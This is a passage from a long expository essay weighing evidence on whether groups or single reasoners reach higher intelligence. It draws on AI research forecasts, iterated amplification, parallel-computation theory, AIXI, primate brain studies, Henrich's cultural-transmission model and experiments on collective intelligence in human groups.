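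The ceiling matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers build better AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a forecast of the kind Trammell has in mind, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Since software has probably improved faster, Forethought concludes that fully automated AI research could keep accelerating even without new hardware. It considers two obstacles, the limited computing power for running experiments in parallel and the months that training takes, and expects more efficient algorithms to ease both.

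Trammell thinks such comparisons are informative but incomplete, because the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

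A ceiling is hard to deny, but nobody knows how high it is or how quickly it moves. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. AI researchers could also bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, because new copies start with everything the old ones know. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to work out quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Experimenters could look for the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

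### Splitting a problem into small pieces

Amdahl's law takes the division of a job as given. Iterated amplification, a method Paul Christiano proposed while at OpenAI, relies on being able to divide almost any hard problem into pieces small enough for a limited reasoner. He meant it for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to do or judge directly.

A person receives a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives these to several copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new assistant to imitate the person and the old assistants working together. The person gets copies of the new assistant, which can handle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The ideal result would be equivalent to an enormous tree of people who each think only briefly. If everyone splits a question into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions. If each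 step takes 15 minutes, the questions go down the tree and the answers come back up in about three hours.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In one task, the system had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. It could work out 64 shuffles by finding where the item lands after 32 and then where another 32 would take it, so six halvings reduce the question to a single shuffle. The system learned to solve such tasks without seeing correct answers to the hard versions. But the researchers had picked problems with a known way of splitting them, and a simple program did the splitting in place of a person.

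Trials with people have had mixed results. In *CrowdForge* (2011), Kittur and colleagues paid online workers to write encyclopedia articles in pieces. Some workers outlined the article, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated these articles higher than ones that single workers wrote for similar pay.

The research organisation Ought tried a harder task in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Participants checked arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Their checks exposed some of the false claims, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even when the whole argument had only a few steps.

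*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny et al., 2017) reports a study of 22 workers in six teams on web development projects. A fixed plan of small tasks helped the teams coordinate but often prevented them from changing course as they worked. An article about a city has an obvious outline, but people often discover how to divide a piece of software only while building it.

Some critics doubt that any amount of brief thinking by separate people can produce an insight that requires one person to have the whole problem in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, raised doubts of this kind about Christiano's proposal in 2018. A person may need to look at two parts of a problem together to notice that they are connected, and if the parts have gone to different people, neither can notice the connection.

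In a precise example from the theory of communication, two people each have a diary with a million slots and want to know whether they are both free in any of them. In the worst case they have to exchange about a million bits, hardly fewer than if one person read out their entire diary. This would take about seven hours at the 39 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for speech, whereas someone who had memorized both diaries could find the answer without exchanging any bits.

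But this shows only that dividing a problem can take a lot of extra work, not that it can be impossible. Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer looks at one symbol at a time and follows a short table of rules, yet can carry out any computation if it has enough time and paper. If thinking is a kind of computation, a large staff of clerks could in principle reproduce any insight by following simple instructions and keeping good notes. Somebody would have to find the right instructions first, and the clerks would be extremely slow.

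### One fast machine in place of a group

A single computer can also imitate a group. It stores every member's memory, advances each member in turn by one step, delivers any messages between them, and repeats. To keep up with a thousand members, it must be a thousand times as fast as one of them and have room for all their memories. A slower machine would reach the same results, but later.

For groups of people, the argument assumes that a computer can simulate a human mind. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, assumes more broadly that computers can simulate every physical process. Most researchers accept this, though some, including the physicist Roger Penrose, don't. For groups of AI agents, the argument assumes little, since the agents are already programs.

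The reverse is not always true, because a thousand slow computers may be unable to keep up with one that is a thousand times as fast. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set a puzzle that depends on this. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a certain 617-digit number, squares that, and so on for almost 80 trillion rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before. Rivest expected the puzzle to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A rival team was close to finishing after about two months because its specially designed circuit did each squaring faster. A thousand more ordinary processors would hardly have helped Fabrot.

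It is much easier to buy a thousand processors than one processor a thousand times as fast, because clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s and manufacturers have mostly added more processors that work side by side. Groups may therefore be the only affordable way to use a large amount of computing power, even where one fast machine would be better.

A defender of the claim about specialisation and coordination can also reply that the simulated group still specialises and coordinates inside the machine. This is a fair point, because a computer that simulates a thousand separate people contains a thousand individuals. So the simulation shows that one machine is enough, but it does not yet show that one reasoner is.

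For that, a single reasoner would have to learn every member's speciality and do all their jobs in turn, remembering the results. People lack the time and memory for this, but nothing in the argument rules it out for a larger or faster mind. Such a reasoner would never need to explain anything to a colleague, but it would lose the benefit of independent errors, because a mistaken belief would affect all its work. It would also still need sensors or informants in many places, for the reason Hayek gave.

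Hutter also warns against equating speed with intelligence. If a mind and everything around it speed up equally, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, but probably only up to a point, because its information is limited. If the extra computing power goes into more minds of the same speed, no individual becomes much more intelligent. The society might, but Hutter doubts that this follows automatically. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it is not obvious how far its intelligence keeps rising as the colony grows.

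### Whether some problems are inherently serial

Rivest's puzzle might have a shortcut that nobody has found. The same doubt arises more generally in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, where it concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. The class P contains those that one computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains those that many computers working in parallel can solve in far fewer steps, growing no faster than a fixed power of log n. The number of computers must grow no faster than a fixed power of n. For a problem of size one million, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square is about 400.

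Addition shows how parallel work can shorten a long calculation. One person adding 1,024 numbers must do 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 helpers, the first round adds the numbers in pairs and leaves 512 sums, the next leaves 256, and the total is ready after ten rounds.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do the work of all the parallel ones in turn. Whether P equals NC is an open question. If it does, large groups of computers could solve every problem in P much faster than one could. Most experts think the two classes differ, as *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) notes. A good test case is working out the output of a network of simple logic gates, where each gate may have to wait for the ones before it. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) describes this as one of the central P-complete problems, which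 means that if it had a fast parallel solution, so would every other problem in P.

The question was still open in early December 2026. Anthropic had just proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about calculations that use only addition and multiplication, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The same post includes an example of a calculation that looks more sequential than it needs to be. All the calculations in VP can be rearranged so that the longest chain of steps grows only like (log n)². This includes computing a determinant, a number that summarises a square table of numbers, even though the usual method clears one column after another and each step depends on the last.

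Fortnow also doubts that large numbers of AI models will soon settle the better-known question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow compares this to many cavemen working together to get to the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. A reader replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years of mathematics in months or even days. The disagreement is partly about serial depth, since adding more cavemen would not have got them to the moon much sooner, but making them think and build a thousand times as fast might have.

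Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They assume that P and NC differ, and argue that many important tasks, including predicting the motion of many interacting particles, are serial in general. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a row each time it produces a piece of text. Writing out a chain of thought adds steps, because the model can build on what it has already written. A longer chain of thought could therefore help with serial tasks where running more copies of the model side by side would not.

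Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. People can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while a hard one requires a long chain of deductions. The illustration is loose, since a large enough team could try different guesses at the same time. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory concerns the worst cases of a problem, so most cases in practice might still be easy to divide, and that an approximate answer that is easy to find in parallel may be good enough.

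A proof that P and NC differ would also leave room for very useful gains from dividing the work. It would mean that some problems can't be reduced to a power of log n steps, but a group might still cut a million steps to a thousand.

### The best possible agent

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The measure adds up how well the agent does across all environments:

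Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

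The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000. It treats every program that fits its observations as a possible description of the world, and gives shorter programs more weight. It chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, so it explores when the information is likely to increase later reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is best on average but not in every environment, so a specialist can still beat it at a particular task.

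AIXI has no members, no division of labour and no culture. The measure depends only on an agent's inputs and outputs, so a company or a society could also have a score if it acted as one agent. Neither could score higher than AIXI, however well organised, so in this sense the highest possible intelligence does not require social structure.

But nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Some of them never stop running, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't stop. Hutter compares AIXI to a chess player who never makes a mistake because they search every possible continuation to the end of the game. Such a search is infeasible, so real players can only get closer to perfection. Hutter's computable version of AIXI considers only programs up to a chosen length, but a limit of 1,000 bits still allows about 10^301 programs, far more than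 the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Another weakness of the theory is that AIXI can't correctly represent a world that contains another AIXI, because it assumes that its environment is computable and AIXI itself is not. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by letting agents reason about other agents of the same kind. The measure also depends on the programming language used to define program length. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can behave very poorly with a badly chosen language, and that the ranking of agents therefore depends partly on the choice of language.

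AIXI's unlimited computing power also makes it a poor guide to whether real reasoners should work alone. Colleagues could tell it what they had seen, but they could never suggest a hypothesis it had not already considered. A reasoner with limited computing power has considered very few hypotheses, and a colleague who has considered different ones may save it years of work.

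## Comparative and historical evidence on brains, societies and culture

Evans and colleagues write that each earlier intelligence explosion was "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". This is a claim about what happened, not about what one reasoner could do in theory, and biologists and archaeologists have evidence for and against it.

### The major transitions

Evans and colleagues take their outline from the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who in 1995 listed eight major transitions in the history of life. Each changed how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger unit. Bacteria became components of complex cells, single cells became bodies, and solitary insects became colonies with sterile workers. The last transition is from primate societies to human societies with language.

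The list is weak evidence about whether better brains mattered. A bigger brain doesn't change how information passes between generations or what reproduces, so it could not have been on the list however much it improved intelligence. The human case also fits the list badly. Critics cited in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* object that people have not merged into a higher-level individual as cells did. People still have their own children, whereas a worker bee reproduces only through its colony. Szathmáry and three colleagues call the human case controversial in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, their introduction to a set of papers on it (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023).

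The transition to many-celled bodies made brains possible through specialised cells. This explains where single minds came from, but an animal with a brain is still one individual, so the transition doesn't explain how intelligence came to exceed the limits of a single mind.

### Group life and brain size

According to Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, living in groups favoured bigger brains. A monkey in a group has to recognise its companions, follow their alliances and manage quarrels, which gets harder as the group grows. Yong (2015), in *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects*, describes how the broadcaster David Attenborough illustrated the idea with four lumps of plasticine. The smallest stood for the brain of a bushbaby, which lives alone. The others, in increasing order of size, stood for those of a colobus monkey from a group of about 15, a guenon from a group of 25 and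 a baboon from a group of 50.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged the social brain hypothesis in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared more than 140 primate species, far more than most earlier studies, and allowed for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had brains about a quarter larger than leaf-eaters of the same weight, while group size and mating system did not improve predictions of brain size. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may take a good memory.

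Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, replied that the diet data were unreliable and that the answer depends on what researchers measure. Across 44 published analyses, diet was consistently related to the size of the whole brain relative to the body, and social life to the absolute size of the brain and to the neocortex, its outer layer. This could explain why studies kept supporting both explanations. Many of the studies did not report enough to calculate effect sizes, so Shultz and Dunbar combined p-values instead, which shows how consistent the two relationships are but not how strong they are.

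Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, allowed for the time brains take to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Brains became relatively larger in lineages that moved to more complex social systems and smaller in those that switched to eating leaves. One possible reason for the effect of diet is that leaf-eaters need a large gut, which leaves less energy for the brain. The difficulty of finding fruit may therefore not be why fruit-eaters have larger brains. Group size itself had a slight negative effect, due entirely to lemurs and their close relatives.

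Diet and social life therefore probably both mattered, and Evans and colleagues are wrong to attribute primate intelligence to group size alone. These comparisons also cannot establish what caused what. Group life may have favoured larger brains, larger brains may have made larger groups manageable, or a rich diet may have supported both.

*Distributed cognition and social brains* (O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues, 2015) compared the brains of 29 species of solitary and social wasps. The mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle learning and memory, were by contrast relatively smaller in the social species, perhaps because a wasp that can rely on signals from its nestmates needs less brain of its own. Yong's article describes mushroom bodies that shrink as colonies grow, but the study found the drop between solitary and social species, and colony size made no difference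 among the social ones.

Not all other insects show the pattern found in wasps. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, studied 11 ant species with similar diets and habitats. Species with larger colonies had larger workers, whose brains were larger only in proportion to their bodies. The same article lists fungus-growing ants whose brains are relatively smaller in more complex societies, and other ants and some bees whose brains are relatively larger in such societies.

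Defenders of the claim can still cite the wasps, which suggest that a society can become more elaborate while its members' brains get simpler. But O'Donnell and colleagues measured brains, not problem solving. Their study doesn't show whether a colony of paper wasps is better than a solitary wasp at any task both have to do, beyond the advantage of having more wasps.

### Larger brains without larger groups

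In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published the results of testing 567 animals individually. The animals came from 36 species, ranging from sparrows to elephants. In one task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then used a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than brain size relative to body size. Among the primates, a varied diet also predicted success, but group size did not.

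In a 2016 study, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 zoo carnivores from 39 species a locked box of food. Species with larger brains for their body size opened it more often, but species that live in larger groups did no better. Bears, which mostly live alone, did best, while mongooses, which often live in groups, never opened it.

Brain volume is a crude measure, because neurons vary in size. In a later study, ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the transparent tube test. A chimpanzee's brain is more than twenty times as large as a raven's, but ravens pack their neurons much more densely. Daniel Sol and colleagues reported in 2022 that bird species with more neurons in the pallium, which corresponds roughly to the mammalian cortex, more often invent new ways of feeding in the wild.

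Neuron counts help explain why elephants don't outthink people. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons to a person's 86 billion, but nearly all of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which mainly controls movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a person's. The long-finned pilot whale is harder to explain because its neocortex has an estimated 37 billion neurons. Either the number of cortical neurons is not enough to explain intelligence, or pilot whales have abilities that nobody has found a way to test.

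These are only correlations across species, and large-brained animals also tend to live longer and take longer to grow up. But a chimpanzee working alone can solve puzzles that no bushbaby can, and division of labour among chimpanzees doesn't explain this. A more capable individual is therefore one way to exceed the limits of a smaller-brained animal's mind.

### Children and apes

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees'. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people are therefore better at everything from an early age. They gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

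On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got 74% right and the apes about half that. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have a specialised ability to learn from others, which later gives them most of their other advantages.

This fits the claim in one way. At two and a half, a child's brain is already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet the children were not clearly better at dealing with objects. Their later superiority in physics and engineering must owe much to teaching. But most of the apes were much closer to adulthood than the children, so the comparison is weak evidence about what an untaught human adult could do. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children. And the ability to learn from others is itself a feature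 of individual brains. If it evolved in our ancestors, then their individual brains improved, though in a way that is useful only around other people.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that people overrate inventors. They attribute most innovations to lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. They think a society produces more innovations when more people are in contact, when they copy one another accurately and when they do things in different ways. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons because an innovation doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

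The comparison probably goes too far, since few people could have replaced Einstein in 1915. Muthukrishna and Henrich also argue that a collective brain makes its individual members more inventive, because they grow up with better concepts to think with. They suggest this is one reason IQ scores rose so much during the twentieth century. If they are right, a person's IQ score partly reflects the society they grew up in.

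Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had earlier modelled how a population's size affects what it can keep. Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Copies usually fall short of the original by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass their teacher by luck or experiment. The best of N people is expected to be better than the average by β ln N. The next generation's average then falls below that best person by α − 0.577β. (The number comes from the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Henrich assumes.) Adding the two gives the change in average skill per generation:

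Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The dividing line is a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners to sustain it, one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670, and one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. If a population falls from 4,000 learners to 800, the first skill keeps improving, but the second begins to decay. People then end up with simpler tools that they can copy more reliably.

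In this model, all N people attempt the same skill and nobody specialises. A larger population gains by having more attempts from which to choose the best and pass it on. If the model is right about human history, a population can accumulate skills beyond what any of its members could invent, without any division of labour.

### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon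 afterwards. Meanwhile, some stone tools became finer, as the model predicts for easier skills.

Henrich estimated that some 4,000 Tasmanians included about 800 potential learners of a given skill, after excluding children, older people and one sex. A cold climate does not seem to explain the Tasmanians' simple toolkit. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

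Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed nearly every part of this. They write that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept producing woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich acknowledged doubts about whether they had ever fished, since the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals. He thought it made little difference whether they lost fishing or never took it up, because other coastal people in cool climates relied on it. But if Tasmanians never fished, the absence of fishing is not evidence that they lost a technology.

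Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best net-maker. In their simulations, population size makes no difference to skill if everyone copies a parent. Henrich had considered this, and multiplied his formula for Δz by p, the fraction of learning that is from the best practitioner. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same. However, skill then stays constant when p is zero, so he in effect assumes that parents pass on their skills without any average loss, which is strange in a model about imperfect copying. If children also fell short of their parents, a population would need to be much larger to keep its skills.

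A decline in skill also doesn't have to lead people to adopt a simpler tool. Vaesen and colleagues imagine people whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 after an epidemic. With fewer people to feed, they might keep using nets, and they might also spend more time practising.

### Pacific islands

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact, because one island's history cannot show how much population size matters. Kline and Boyd counted tools for fishing and gathering seafood, and the parts of each tool. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a baited crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii had 250 times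 as many people (275,000) and between five and six times as many kinds of tool (71). The Trobriand Islands had only 19, despite having 8,000 people and plenty of contact with their neighbours.

Other tests have given conflicting results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and one of small-scale food-producing societies on several continents supported population size. The other six did not, and several found that toolkits depended on environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* reports that two Inuit groups in Greenland, with only a few hundred people each, made complex equipment. Kline and Boyd reply to such cases that the model concerns everyone a learner can learn from, and that studies of mainland peoples often had no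 data on contact between groups. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because unrecorded contacts could always explain a surprisingly good toolkit. Laboratory experiments can control contact, but their results have also been mixed.

Vaesen and colleagues raise another problem, which matters more for the claim about specialisation. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time carpenter can master techniques that a part-time one cannot. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for this. A larger population could therefore have better tools because it has more people to copy from, as in Henrich's model, or because it divides the work. These explanations partly conflict, since specialisation reduces the number of people who practise each skill. The island data fit both, so they support group routes in general without showing that specialisation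 is the cause.

### How brains and culture may have driven each other

About three million years ago our ancestors had brains of around 450 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. The brain of *Homo erectus* ranged from about 600 to more than 1,100, and people today average about 1,350. Individual brains thus tripled in size in the lineage that developed language and complex technology.

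Culture may have caused much of this growth. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, so toolmaking began before most of the increase. The human brain also needs a lot of energy. According to Grabowski and colleagues, it uses about 20% of the body's resting energy in adults and up to 66% in childhood. Tools and cooking made more energy available, and as skills accumulated, a brain that could learn them became more useful. People with such brains could then add more skills. *Animal and human innovation* notes that Muthukrishna and Henrich favour this kind of feedback loop. It seems more plausible than the view that either brains or culture alone drove the process, though it is hard to test because it happened only once.

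Researchers have informally tested what happens when an animal with a different brain grows up in human culture. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child. After years of training she could say about four words. This was an unfair test, because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. A bonobo called Kanzi later learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols on a keyboard. But no ape has learned to read a book or teach arithmetic, however much human company it had.

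History allows the opposite comparison, between similar brains in different cultures. Human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. A child born 50,000 years ago could probably have learned calculus in a modern school. Evans and colleagues have a strong case for the period since then, because people became much more capable without larger brains.

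The years between are less clear. Toolmaking developed faster after people stopped making the Acheulean handaxe between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, and some researchers credit an improvement in the brain, such as better working memory. *The acheulean handaxe* argues that an improvement about 100,000 years ago could account for the signs of modern behaviour that appear in Africa soon afterwards, but not for their disappearance between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and their later return. Population growth as an explanation doesn't fit the dates well either, because genetic estimates cited by Vaesen and colleagues put Europe's population at a historic low when the new technologies of the Upper Palaeolithic appeared there.

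Brains and culture combine to produce human intelligence somewhat as width and height combine to produce a rectangle's area, so neither can be assigned a separate share. An ape in a human family gets little from the culture, and a person without any culture would have little to think with. The phrase "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware" is a fair description of how human intelligence grew over the last 50,000 years, but not over the three million years before that.

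### Writing, notation and instruments

Some of the most useful products of culture help people to think alone. Multiplying 47 by 86 in one's head is difficult because one has to remember 282 while working out 3,760. On paper, one can reach the answer, 4,042, by working with two digits at a time and remembering very little. The method depends on digits whose value changes with their position. Indian mathematicians developed this system, scholars writing in Arabic spread it, and Fibonacci promoted it in Europe in 1202. Anyone who does the multiplication alone today uses a tool that many people developed over centuries.

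Instruments extend the senses in the same way. In January 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter with a telescope that magnified about 20 times. A thousand people looking at Jupiter with the naked eye and averaging their sketches would not have found them. Galileo ground his own lenses, but he got the idea for the telescope from Dutch spectacle-makers, who depended on generations of glassmakers.

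One person can occasionally make such a tool almost alone. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read any language, spent about twelve years devising a script for Cherokee and finished it in 1821. It had 86 characters, one for nearly every syllable, and thousands of Cherokee soon learned to read it. He knew writing was possible because he had seen white settlers communicate with marks on paper, but he had to work out for himself how the marks could represent speech.

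Sequoyah's achievement is exceptional, and modern instruments are usually far too complex for one person to create. An astronomer working alone can study an early galaxy with data from the James Webb Space Telescope, but thousands of specialists spent more than two decades designing and building the telescope.

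## Controlled experiments with human groups

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who joins a group, how large it is and what its members know, and compare it with people who do the same task alone. In a historical case such as Tasmania, they can't increase the population and see what changes. But laboratory experiments usually use volunteers who have never met and tasks that take a few hours at most.

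### The c factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and intelligence tests use this pattern to give each person a general score. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for an equivalent factor in groups, called the c factor. They had 40 groups of three people spend up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Each group then played draughts (checkers) against a computer. A second study had 152 groups of two to five people and replaced draughts with an architectural design task.

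Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores in that study and 44% in the second. In tests of individuals, the general factor usually accounts for 30–50%.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of tasks. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with each other, the largest factor accounts for a share of

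(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, this gives 42%. Five uncorrelated tasks would give 20%, and ten tasks with a correlation of 0.28 would give 35%. Because the percentage also depends on the number of tasks, the correlation is more informative, and 0.28 is modest.

Groups with higher c scores also did better at draughts (a correlation of 0.52) and at the design task (0.28). Their members' intelligence mattered less. In the two studies combined, c had a correlation of 0.15 with members' average score on an intelligence test, 0.19 with the highest score in the group, and 0.26 with members' average score on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Among groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, c was lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women had higher c scores, mostly because the women did better on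 the eyes test.

The study is weak evidence that a group needs social skills more than intelligence, though people often read it that way. The correlation for social skills (0.26) is not much higher than the one for intelligence (0.19), and the researchers measured how evenly people talked without controlling it. Taking turns may make a group better, or people may be readier to let everyone speak when all the members are competent.

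### Challenges to the c factor

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor explains little about how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) defended the factor against this criticism.

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis gave three tasks to 86 groups that communicated only by text chat. Groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another. The largest factor in their data accounted for 42% of the variance, but it would account for 33% even if the three tasks were unrelated. They suggest in LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that Woolley's factor measures the ability to work well face to face. Text chat probably doesn't fully explain their result, because Engel, Woolley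 and colleagues found a factor in text-only groups too. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* reports that, across eight tasks, this factor accounted for 41% of the variance online and 49% face to face.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a more basic objection in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the differences. Bates and Gupta also found no benefit from having more women or taking turns more evenly.

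Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, almost the same as in 2010, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.50. How members worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by their individual skill. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes how they worked together as about twice as important. But in *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object that the 22 studies all came from the same research team and used its own online tests. Most of the studies left out of the analysis had reached different conclusions.

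The pattern of replications raises doubts about the theory. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found 19 independent samples. Every attempt by Woolley's team and its collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by other researchers failed at least partly. Those failures may have occurred because the other researchers used different tasks or too few groups. Rowe and colleagues calculate that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships reliably.

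They also found that c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on tasks outside the original tests, across 857 groups. This accounts for about 7% of the variance. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance in the few studies that measured it. However, three earlier and larger reviews of group performance found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' IQ, so an employer might predict a group's performance just as well with ordinary intelligence tests.

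Recent work has moved away from a single factor. Rowe and colleagues (2024) found that two factors, roughly knowledge and reasoning, fitted their data better than one, though they had only 29 groups. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed the same number of studies and groups as the 2021 paper and found three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) arranged in a hierarchy. The model fitted best for established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together.

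*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the eyes test partly measures vocabulary and that many people get nearly full marks. In the paper's own study of pairs, ability and confidence mattered about equally, and social sensitivity mattered less. If the eyes test partly measures verbal ability, its link with c is weaker evidence that social skills matter more than intelligence. Groups probably differ in how well they perform across tasks, but the evidence that these differences are independent of their members' ability is poor.

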